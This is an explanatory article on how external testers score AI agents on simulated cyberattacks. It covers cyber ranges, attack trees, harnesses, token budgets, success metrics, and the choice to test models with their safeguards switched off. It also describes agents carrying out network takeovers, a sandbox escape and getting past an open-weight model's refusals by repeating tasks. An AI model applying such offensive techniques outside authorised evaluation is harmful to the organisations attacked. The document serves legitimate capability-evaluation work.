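# How external testers score AI agents on simulated cyberattacks

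## What a scenario benchmark measures and who runs one

A scenario benchmark is a set of simulated cyberattacks that testers use to measure how far an AI system can carry an attack without human help. Each scenario has a final objective, such as control of a company's network, which the system can reach only by completing several steps that depend on one another. The testers run the system repeatedly and publish the number or percentage of successes. AI companies and governments use these results when judging how much a new model could help an attacker. External testers, which are organizations other than the model's developer, include the company Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

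### Agents, harnesses and attempts

Testers run an agent through each scenario. An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot scan a network or open a file on its own. The harness is the software that lets it do these things. It gives the model tools such as a command line, keeps a memory of earlier events, and runs a loop in which the model writes a command, the harness executes it, and the output goes back to the model as the basis for the next command. Models process text in tokens, which are word fragments, and testers count tokens to measure how much work an agent has done.

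An agent's success rate can depend heavily on its harness. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan's survey of public benchmarks, describes a set of 40 simulated networks. Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of them with an older harness and in 37 with one that separated planning from execution. The success rate therefore reflects the model and harness together, even when a headline mentions only the model.

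An attempt is one run of one agent on one task or scenario, from a fresh start until the agent succeeds or hits a limit. UK AISI explains that the limit may be on turns of the loop, tokens, time or money. A limit on tokens is called a token budget. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's April 2026 test of an Anthropic model, allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the institute's simulated networks. Testers make several attempts because the same agent can succeed on one and fail on the next.

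### Narrow tasks and the hidden flag

Many cyber tests are modeled on capture the flag, a type of hacking competition. The organizers hide a secret string, the flag, inside deliberately vulnerable software. A contestant can get the flag only by finding a flaw and writing a working exploit (a method of using the flaw in an attack), so having the flag proves success. In Irregular's version, the flag is usually a random string in a file, in memory or elsewhere in the test environment. The company prefers such clear-cut success criteria because they keep expert judgment, and the subjectivity it brings, out of the raw results.

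Most flag challenges are narrow tasks, which are self-contained and test one skill, such as exploiting a known kind of flaw or breaking weak cryptography. The agent receives a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools.

Irregular's own collection of narrow tasks goes by the name Atomic Challenges, or Atomic Tasks in some of its posts. It covers three domains:

- Network Attack Simulation, which includes mapping a network and dealing with its protocols, firewalls and file servers.
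- Vulnerability Research and Exploitation, which includes reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product), code scrutiny, cryptography and exploit development.
- Evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools.

Each Network Attack Simulation challenge has a single, well-scoped objective, although the name may suggest a full scenario. A high score in that domain therefore reflects success on narrow tasks and doesn't measure how often an agent completes scenarios.

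Irregular sorts the challenges into five levels of difficulty using SOLVE, its system for scoring how hard a flaw is to find and exploit. The lowest level, "strawman", only checks that the system can follow simple instructions. A practitioner with limited experience should be able to solve easy challenges. Medium ones take several steps, and hard ones require several different insights and a nontrivial implementation. Expert challenges are meant to be difficult even for leading specialists. Irregular writes most of the challenges itself and keeps them private because a model may have memorized the solutions to public ones during training. As a result, outsiders cannot inspect the tasks behind a published score.

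### How narrow tasks filled up in 2025

A test is saturated when the strongest models succeed on nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them. In November 2025, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had mostly saturated Irregular's narrow tasks, including those it rated as hard, but that no model it had tested had solved any of its new scenarios.

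Three weeks later, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* quantified the change. Success on the hard tier stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. That figure looks short of saturation partly because each point on the curve averages several of the most capable models of its moment over a fixed set of tasks, so the best of them may well have scored higher. The harnesses also changed over this period, so the rise reflects both better models and better harnesses, as Irregular acknowledges. The curve cannot show how much each contributed.

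Irregular was also introducing a new product when it declared the old tests inadequate, so it helps to look for the same trend elsewhere. By Irregular's account, scores on Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, although models may have seen the answers to public tasks. UK AISI's suite provides a better check. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, all current frontier models (the most capable models of the day) have fully solved the institute's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

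Saturation is uneven, though. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's flagship model averaged 100% success in both the network and vulnerability domains of the Atomic Challenges but 52% in evasion, about the same as the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Narrow tasks can still distinguish skills that models have from those they have only in part, but they cannot test whether an agent can combine its skills.

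### What a scenario adds

Real attackers string together many actions across several machines over hours, days or weeks. To reflect this, UK AISI built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute calls a simulated network of this kind a cyber range.

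Because the steps depend on each other, the test also measures how well an agent connects them. An agent may need a password from one machine to enter another, so it has to recognize that the password is useful, keep track of it and work out where to use it. If it misses the password, it may never reach the later steps, even if it could have handled them well. *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's December 2025 description of its scenario benchmark, calls this work of sequencing and adapting actions toward an objective "orchestration". It notes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors.

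GLM-5.2, for example, is an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, and Irregular tested a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model solved three Atomic Tasks that required multi-step exploitation and low-level debugging, but it solved no scenarios. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploitation stage, then failed to complete the rest of the chain. Irregular judged its technical depth on bounded tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which did better on the scenarios.

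Irregular interprets this as a gap in sustained execution, which is probably right. But it also found GLM-5.2 less reliable than the other three models, and even a small chance of error at each step makes failure more likely as the chain gets longer. Part of the gap may come from this unreliability rather than from a separate weakness in planning. A scenario benchmark records a failed attempt whichever of the two is the cause.

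Irregular also argues for scenarios on the grounds that tests made up only of narrow tasks conceal failures of integration and "therefore underestimate operational risk". This argument is harder to follow, because concealing a model's failures makes it look more capable than it is, which would lead a reader to overestimate the risk. It is safer to conclude that narrow scores are a poor guide in either direction. A high score does not establish that an agent can finish an attack, and once models score near the maximum on narrow tasks, the scores no longer show further progress toward finishing one.

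Ten months after Irregular reported that no tested model had solved any of the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once.

Irregular also runs a third suite, separate from its scenario benchmark. *FrontierCyber* tests agents on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no attack path laid out in advance. An agent that succeeds has broken into a product that people use, though under controlled conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and this result does not affect its scenario score.

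### The testers and their access

An external tester's access to a model depends first on who holds the parameters. The tester can download a copy of an open-weight model, and all three bodies have tested one such model, GLM-5.2. A closed model runs only on infrastructure the developer controls, so the tester needs the developer's cooperation, especially to test before release.

Irregular is a private company that began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). It works directly with developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic in its published cyber tests, and can get more access than a customer has. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that it and OpenAI tested the model without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in deployment, because they wanted to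 measure the model's full capabilities. Irregular publishes summaries on its own site. Its results also appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with their models, and Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists those for OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.

UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year, according to its own profile. It tests leading models before and after launch, and the government has told Parliament that it will test both open and closed models, wherever they come from. AISI gets early access by working closely with the companies. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in global networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for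 dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. AISI published its findings on its own site six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI also collaborates with Irregular on research into token budgets, so the two testers' work is not entirely separate.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's website now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order in late September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The assessments it published before then carry the name CAISI. Its remit covers unclassified tests of American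 and foreign AI systems for capabilities that may threaten national security, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Access to American developers' models rests on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CIO Dive names OpenAI and Anthropic as earlier partners. The agreements cover testing before release and further assessment afterwards. Results can appear on NIST's site, as with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report completed about three weeks after the model's release.

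### Three figures a reader will meet

Published scenario results mostly take one of three forms. The average success rate, taken over all attempts and scenarios, reflects how reliably an agent reaches the final objective. A second measure counts the scenarios an agent solved at least once, even if its other attempts failed. The third is the average number of steps completed per attempt, including attempts that don't reach the final objective.

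The choice of figure can change how capable a model looks. On Irregular's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of only 28%, but it solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once. On UK AISI's 32-step network, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged 16 steps, half of the attack, but a count of finished attempts would give it a zero because it never completed all 32.

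## Building the scenarios

To build a scenario, a tester invents an organization, simulates its computer network and sets the attacker an objective inside it. These choices largely determine the success rate, because the same agent will do better on a network with more routes to the objective, weaker defenses or a better starting position. Irregular describes its method for CyScenarioBench in a post it labels a working draft. AISI has published outlines of several ranges, and some of its choices differ from Irregular's.

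### From a real incident to an attack tree

Irregular bases its scenarios on real cyber incidents. For each incident, its researchers identify the attacker's decisions, the constraints on those decisions and the conditions in the victim's network that mattered. They formalize these as an attack tree, then build a new simulated organization in which an agent can attempt a similar attack. The agent faces the kinds of choices that a real attacker faced, but in an organization it cannot have read about.

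An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to reach a goal. The goal sits at the top, with subgoals below it and single actions at the bottom. At some points the attacker needs every branch below (an "and" node), while at others any one branch will do (an "or" node). Suppose the goal is to copy the payroll records of an invented furniture company:

- Copy the payroll records (needs both A and B)
  - A. Get an account that can open the payroll system (either will do)
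    - A1. Persuade someone in finance to give up a password
    - A2. Find a password that someone read out in a recorded meeting
  - B. Reach the part of the network where the payroll system runs (either will do)
    - B1. Take over an outdated server that connects to it
    - B2. Use an IT contractor's remote access

There are two ways to get the account and two ways to reach the system, which makes four complete paths. Options add at an "or" node and multiply at an "and" node, so a tree with a few more branches can have more paths than a builder could test by hand.

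Irregular annotates each node with the capabilities it requires and the features of the environment it depends on, because the tree alone doesn't show the order of events or the circumstances in which an action works. A2, for instance, would need an agent that can transcribe speech and a network that contains the recording. The annotations let evaluators judge whether an agent chose a branch that was available at the time, which the final result alone wouldn't show.

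Investigators can reconstruct only the attacks that somebody noticed, so a benchmark based on incidents may lean toward the noisier ones. SpecterOps, a security company that designed and built ranges for AISI, has another source. Its marketing page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, advertises attack paths that the company's experts have carried out in clients' networks. These paths don't depend on anyone having caught an intruder, but they reflect the habits of one company's staff. Both sources consist mostly of attacks that humans planned, and an AI agent may attack differently.

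### The simulated organization

Irregular builds its networks from containers, which are isolated packages of software that share the core of one machine's operating system. The networks contain what an office would have, including web applications, login portals, an internal wiki and security controls. Some systems are old or badly configured, as in a real company, and the agent has to search methodically for the weak ones.

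The benchmark also includes simulated employees, whom an agent can try to deceive. How they communicate and how alert they are to security vary by role. Irregular says it bases their reactions on security research into human behavior. In some scenarios, the agent must also find login details in recordings of simulated meetings.

These features bring deception into the test, which a software-only network would leave out. They also require the builder to choose settings, such as how trusting the finance clerk is. A slightly more trusting clerk will improve the results of every agent that tries that branch, and Irregular's description contains no measure of how trusting the simulated employees are. Failure on a meeting recording is also ambiguous, because the speech-to-text software may have garbled the password.

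AISI avoids these complications by starting later in the attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's early range-building, Ghanem (2025) explained that its ranges assume the attacker has just gained initial access, so an agent doesn't have to trick anyone to get in. This makes the test cleaner, but the completion rate covers only the part of an attack that follows the break-in.

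Ghanem's team also rejected containers, which suit small networks of Linux servers. Corporate networks run Windows as well, and Ghanem expected trouble hosting Windows in containers or adding realistic monitoring. AISI instead chose virtual machines, each a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. These gave AISI close control over the network's layout.

Virtual machines made the network in Zero Energy, a later and harder AISI range, more realistic in general, but they also led AISI to remove a realistic defense. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they didn't work well with virtual machines running inside one another.

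### Tasks, paths and campaigns

Irregular defines three levels of evaluation, each nested in the next. A task-level test covers a single action from the tree, such as A2 in the furniture company, so it resembles a narrow task. A path-level test still covers only part of the operation, but it follows one branch through several steps, so it also measures planning and the use of information from much earlier in the attempt.

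A campaign-level test is a full attack simulation with several possible paths, obstacles and uncertainty. Testers can see whether an agent that chooses badly notices and tries something else. According to Irregular, campaigns are complex to design and carry a risk of contamination, which means that a scenario or its solution ends up in a model's training data.

At all levels, Irregular intends to record whether and how agents fail, for instance by planning their way into a dead end. This information can help a developer understand what is holding a model back, but little of it is published. Irregular's July 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol give a single count for 11 scenarios, with no breakdown by level. Irregular describes the scenarios as full workflows, so they are unlikely to be single tasks, but readers can't tell how many offered a real choice of path.

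### UK AISI's ranges

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated corporate network. The 32-step attack on it involves reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, whereas AISI describes the end of the attack as full network takeover. Both descriptions may refer to the same final steps, but anyone comparing results needs to know which event counts as completing the attack.

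Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The agent has to get through ordinary office technology before it reaches the industrial part. When Claude Mythos Preview first failed this range, it got stuck in the office part, and AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. To measure that skill separately, a builder can add a second starting position beyond the office part.

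Doing Life has 23 steps and more hardening (settings and products that make a system harder to attack). Every machine runs antivirus software, and AISI disabled older network protocols. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which summarizes AISI's tests, rates Doing Life about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol do not fit that rating well, since it finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts but did not finish Doing Life in any attempt. Three attempts at Doing Life reached step 21, so much of the extra difficulty may lie in the last two steps.

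AISI and SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent has to recover an administrator's credential from the research section. AISI says Zero Energy has stronger controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route planted by its designers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

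### Steps, milestones and human hours

Ghanem describes dividing a task into checkpoints, fixed in advance by the designers, so that testers can see how far a failed attempt got. The Last Ones scenario has two layers of checkpoints, with 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. The chart accompanying The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* labels the milestones from M1 (initial reconnaissance) to M9 (full network takeover).

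The designer of a range decides what counts as a step, and steps have no standard size. Cooling Tower has fewer than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but no model had solved it when one first completed The Last Ones. The number of steps is therefore not a sound basis for ranking ranges by difficulty. Even within one range, an agent that completes 16 of 32 steps has not necessarily done half of the work.

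The time a human needs is a rough common scale, and testers can estimate it in several ways. Ghanem notes that public hacking competitions provide a free baseline, because the organizers record how long contestants took. The most commonly quoted time is that of the first team to solve a challenge, but since that team is the fastest, its time is a poor guide to how long a typical expert would take. AISI has had people attempt its private challenges and seen how far they got. This becomes expensive when a scenario takes days, so testers may have to ask experts for an estimate instead.

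In its April 2026 post, AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but doesn't say how it reached that figure. This averages about 38 minutes per step. The estimate would be more useful if AISI described the expert it had in mind and said whether that person already knows the route, because attackers can spend much of their time searching places that turn out to be irrelevant. Without those details, the estimate is best read as meaning days rather than weeks.

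### One path, several or none

A planted path is practical because the builder knows that a solution exists, can list its steps and can ask a human to follow it. But a planted flaw may act as a clue. If a network contains little besides the intended route, anything odd in it is probably there for a reason. Ghanem found that ranges for training people often have this fault, because they exist to demonstrate a particular vulnerability and do little to confuse the player. An attack on a corporate network is much more open-ended, and a promising series of flaws may lead nowhere.

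Adding paths makes a scenario more realistic but can make it easier. Suppose each of the four actions in the furniture company's tree works half the time, independently of the others. If A1 and B1 are the only path, the agent has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of success. With all four actions available and time to try them, it has a 75% chance of getting the account and a 75% chance of reaching the system, so it succeeds about 56% of the time, even though it is no more skilled at any action. The real gain would usually be smaller, because failed branches use up the token budget and an agent that misjudges one system may misjudge the next in the same way.

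In Zero Energy, AISI gave the agents an objective but planted no route to it. The two OpenAI models that solved it formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behavior, which is a good argument for testing the most capable models this way. But a failed attempt yields less information when there is no predefined list of steps, and a planted route is probably still the better test for weaker models.

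### A few long scenarios or many short ones

Long scenarios take a lot of time to build and run. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and one of the models needed a median of 42.6 hours to complete it. Testers who use long scenarios therefore end up with few of them. In May 2026, AISI reported on two ranges, so an odd design choice in either would have affected half of its evidence. Irregular has 11 scenarios, so each accounts for about nine percentage points of the share of scenarios solved at least once.

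*RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that joins separate vulnerable programs into networks. It has produced 1,148 ranges covering 287 attack chains, an average of four per chain. An agent that can't handle a chain will probably fail on several versions of it, so the ranges provide less evidence than their number suggests. Still, 287 chains is far more than anyone has built by hand for this purpose. All the chains are linear and center on publicly known vulnerabilities.

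Ghanem argued in early 2025 that generated ranges are less coherent because software can combine attack steps from an existing set but has difficulty spreading a story across a network. He gives the example of a suspicious PDF in one part of the network that reveals the structure of another, a clue that a designer can plan only with the whole network in mind. *RangeFactory*'s straight chains suggest that his objection is still partly valid.

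Large totals can also mislead when a collection mixes scenarios with other material. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of more than 10,000 instances at five levels of difficulty, from beginner to elite. The collection includes cyber ranges, but one set of multiple-choice questions has about 10,000 entries, so the total is almost no guide to how much evidence the collection offers about whole attacks.

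A tester could reasonably use both designs, with many short chains to show where agents usually fail and a few long scenarios to show whether they can sustain an attack. Averaging all the scores would be a poor idea because the short chains, being more numerous, would largely determine the result.

### With or without active defenders

An active defender is a person or program that notices an attack and responds while it is under way. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have none, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. This makes the test repeatable, because every attempt runs against the same network and an unusually quick defender can't cause a failure. It also makes the target easier than many real ones, and in April 2026 AISI wrote that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models.

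Some designs are intermediate. Doing Life and Zero Energy run protective software on their machines, but Zero Energy has no security team, human or AI, to respond to what the software finds. Irregular describes monitoring tools that react to the attacker's actions, but doesn't say how many scenarios have them or how strongly they react.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) puts an AI agent on the defending side of a simulated enterprise with about 20 machines. The attacker gets its own attack machine and the addresses of the systems on the network's outer edge. The defender has full network documentation, administrative access to every machine and the monitoring system. This is closer to a real contest, but the score depends on both agents. A better defender will lower the attacker's success rate even if the attacking model is the same, so testers have to keep the defender constant and name it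 when they publish.

### Private or public scenarios

Irregular keeps every CyScenarioBench scenario private to avoid contamination, as it does with its narrow tasks. It also designs the networks, constraints and sequences of decisions from scratch rather than taking them from published challenges. Ghanem also sees contamination as a problem in public hacking challenges, because contestants like to publish their solutions.

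Public scenarios let other people find mistakes, repeat a test and run a different model under the same conditions. But they also become outdated quickly. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gathered the challenges in CAIBench's basic set from public repositories, and they already describe that set as saturated.

Keeping scenarios secret doesn't guarantee that they stay out of training data. With a closed model, everything the agent reads passes through the developer's infrastructure. The developer can promise not to train on it, but readers can't verify this. Readers also have to take the tester's word for the quality and difficulty of private scenarios and the absence of errors. This matters more when the tester works with the companies whose models it is assessing.

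Irregular acknowledges other limitations:

- Simulated environments can't fully reproduce the complexity, defenses and human behavior of live systems.
- Its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attempt, and how well the agent keeps track of the state of the network, are still coarse.
- The benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several AI agents working together, or fully explore how the settings used to run a model affect its performance.

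The list omits the difficulty of outside checking, which is arguably the most important limitation for someone who sees only the published percentage.

There are compromises between publishing scenarios and keeping them private. *RangeFactory* keeps its exploit guides, working attack code and complete records of attempts separate from the evaluation material, and releases them only for research under a controlled policy. This also reduces the risk that the solutions help a real attacker. A tester with a private set could publish scenarios after retiring them, or let an independent expert inspect the live ones in confidence. It could also disclose the number of steps and a human completion time for each scenario without giving away a solution, much as AISI has done for The Last Ones. On balance, the case for private scenarios seems strong because memorized answers would defeat the purpose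 of the test, but it only justifies hiding the solutions.

### Checking that a scenario can be solved

The most direct way to check that a scenario can be completed is for a person to complete it before any model tries, with the same starting position and tools that the agent will have. The builder can save that solution as a script and rerun it after every change to the network. *RangeFactory* automates the process by deriving from actual attacks what each stage needs and what access it provides, joining the stages and validating the chain from end to end. In a related method, builders of training exercises for people write the scenario in a formal description language that software can check. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* cites one such language, by Russo and colleagues, with built-in verification.

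Irregular's account of its method doesn't mention such a check, though the company may well carry one out. The omission mattered most when no tested model had solved any of Irregular's scenarios, because outsiders can't tell a scenario that is too hard from one that is broken when both score zero. A single success shows that a scenario can be solved, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of them.

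Zero Energy was harder to confirm as solvable because it had no planted route, and so no reference solution to run. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays another outlet's account that the review found no complete route to the objective. AISI therefore couldn't be sure that the range was solvable until a model reached the objective.

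The error that did turn up made the range easier. AISI had meant the models to break in from outside first, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's acknowledgment that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise."

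The effect of a flaw on a published average depends on its direction. Suppose a benchmark has *n* scenarios of equal weight and *k* of them can't be solved. Then

reported average = (*n* − *k*) / *n* × average on the solvable scenarios.

If one scenario in ten is broken, a model that succeeds half the time on the others scores 45%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The gap between models also shrinks, so true averages of 60% and 40% become 54% and 36%. The ranking stays the same, but the models appear to have more room to improve on the benchmark than they do.

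An unintended shortcut, by contrast, inflates scores. If it raises the success rate on one of the ten scenarios from 20% to 100%, the overall average rises by eight percentage points. It may also change how the models rank, because some agents will find the shortcut and others won't. Intermittent flaws are the hardest to spot. If a necessary service fails to start in one attempt out of five, no agent's expected success rate on that scenario can exceed 80%, and the lost attempts look like unreliability in the model.

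OpenAI reviewed one of its measures of AI self-improvement, a test outside cybersecurity, and found that some problems weren't solvable under the test conditions. This made the overall results harder to interpret, and OpenAI updated the suite. To find such problems in a scenario benchmark, testers can read the records of failed attempts, look for a step at which every agent stops, and have a person try that step in the same environment.

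A repaired scenario counts as a new one when results are compared. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and test agents from one starting position outside it and one inside. Agents that start outside will have to carry out a longer attack than the one the two OpenAI models completed.

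## Setting the conditions of an attempt

A model's success rate on a finished scenario also depends on the conditions the tester sets for each attempt. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) writes the measured quantity as

*A*(*M*, *π*; *D*, *I*, *E*, *H*, *B*).

An agent's score is the expected success rate of model *M* under protocol *π* (the procedure it follows), given the tasks *D*, the information *I* that the agent can see, the environment *E*, the harness *H* and the budget *B*. The scenario's builder has already chosen *D* and most of *E*. The tester has to fix the rest before the first attempt, and the score applies only to that combination of settings.

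### The model and its reasoning effort

One model name can cover several checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved at different points in training), so conflicting results for the same model can both be correct. A developer may also give a tester one checkpoint and release another. AISI received two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one did not complete the Cooling Tower range, while the later one became the first model to complete both Cooling Tower and The Last Ones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

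Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before they act. More reasoning can prevent mistakes, but it uses up the token budget faster, so the agent gets fewer actions. AISI's researchers used high effort on their non-cyber benchmarks and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call. They chose that cap because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, reportedly peaks there. The best cap for a network attack may well be different.

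### Safeguards off or on

Developers of closed models train them to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that detect suspicious use, and ban people who misuse the service. With these safeguards on, an agent may stop at its first hostile command, and the tester would record a failure without learning whether the model had the skill to continue.

Testers switch safeguards off to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. An attacker might word a request in a way that gets past them, or steal the model's parameters. Developers' safety rules also refer to what a model is capable of. For example, OpenAI (2026) says GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because of what the model can do "with the right tools and access". A test of a product that blocks most attacks could miss that capability.

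Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the deployed cyber safeguards, and warns that the test is not a direct assessment of the protected model's potential for real-world misuse. The model's 28% average on the scenarios therefore doesn't show how often a malicious customer would succeed. To estimate that, a tester would have to turn the safeguards on and have skilled people try to get around them. Repeating the scenarios with safeguards on, but without those people, would probably give too low a figure, because a determined attacker won't give up at the first refusal.

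The distinction matters less for open-weight models. Their developers can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and users can often reverse refusal training easily, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by repeating those tasks a few times. Repeats give the agent extra chances, so they are also part of the test conditions.

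### The harness and its tools

Yan's example of 3 networks rising to 37 shows how much a harness can matter. One reason is memory. A long attack produces far more text than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. In AISI's study, where the smallest window was 200,000 tokens, the harness used compaction. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier turns and continued from the summary. Without a method like this, a budget of 100 million tokens would be of little use. But a summary can lose a detail, such as a password that the agent will need 300 turns later.

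The tester also has to decide whether every model gets the same harness. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the same harness for all its models so that differences in the results come from the models. But a harness may suit one model better than another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of governments that includes Britain and the United States, recommends choosing according to the purpose. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, but testers should document each change, the reason for it and its effect. The guidance doesn't formally cover agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

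Tools are part of the harness and need the same care. On The Last Ones, AISI's agents had Kali Linux, which bundles standard security software, and some additional cyber tools. An agent without them would have to write its own, which takes tokens and introduces errors. Limits on tools can matter too. In AISI's non-cyber tests, any command that ran for more than 180 seconds ended with an error. In a cyber test, a limit like that could prevent an agent from completing a slow network scan, even if running the scan was the right decision.

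The harness made a large difference on one test outside cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models handle unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a new adapter between the model and the test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Reporting the best of several harnesses

Some testers try several harnesses and publish the best result. Irregular reports the success rate of the strongest harness for FrontierCyber, but it doesn't say whether its scenario averages also come from the best harness.

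Testers have good reason to report the result from the best harness, because an attacker can choose among harnesses and a result from a poor one would understate the threat. But the highest of several measurements tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose a tester tries three harnesses, each with a true success rate of 30%, and makes 10 attempts with each. The highest of the three measured rates will be about 42% on average, although the harnesses are equally good. This effect shrinks with more attempts per harness and grows with more harnesses. The tester can remove it by choosing the best harness on one batch of attempts and publishing that harness's results on a fresh batch.

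The score also depends on whether the tester picks one best harness overall or the best one for each scenario. Suppose harness A succeeds in 90% of attempts on one scenario and 10% on another, and harness B does the reverse. Each averages 50%, but taking the better harness for each scenario gives an average of 90%, which neither achieved across the two scenarios. The 90% figure applies to an attacker who knows in advance which harness suits which network, or who can try both. If a report gives only a "best harness" score, readers can't tell which calculation the tester used.

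### What the agent knows and where it starts

Internet access lets an agent look up manuals and recent security news. In one of Irregular's tests on real software, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off area for running code. It looked through the software's code repository and found a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet, which gave the model its first lead. Internet access also makes attempts harder to repeat, because online content changes. *Agent in a Bottle* allows unrestricted access but routes it through a proxy, an intermediary that lets the testers control and track what the agent uses.

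Giving the agent more access at the start shortens the attack. On AISI's ranges, the agent starts inside the network, and working login details would shorten the attack further. The target's settings can also shorten it. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites, with the browser's content sandbox disabled. Under ordinary settings, a complete attack would also have required escaping that sandbox.

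Hints raise scores by removing some of the search. An agent told which of 20 servers is vulnerable doesn't have to examine the other 19. Irregular gives no such hints in FrontierCyber. A scenario's prompt can also reveal more than its author intended, for example by naming a product that matters only to the solution.

Feedback during the attempt is a less obvious kind of help. In AISI's cyber tests, the system told agents whether they had completed the task but gave no partial credit. Such feedback can have a large effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers raised their scores by 25 percentage points if they learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points if they didn't. The effect may be smaller in a cyberattack, where an agent can often see that it has gained access.

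### Limits on time and turns

A time limit penalizes slow models. It also penalizes models whose developers' servers respond slowly, though server speed has nothing to do with hacking skill. *Agent in a Bottle* gives agents 10 hours per attempt and lets them check how much time remains. A 10-hour limit would have cut off most of the successful attempts by the OpenAI model that needed a median of 42.6 hours to complete Zero Energy.

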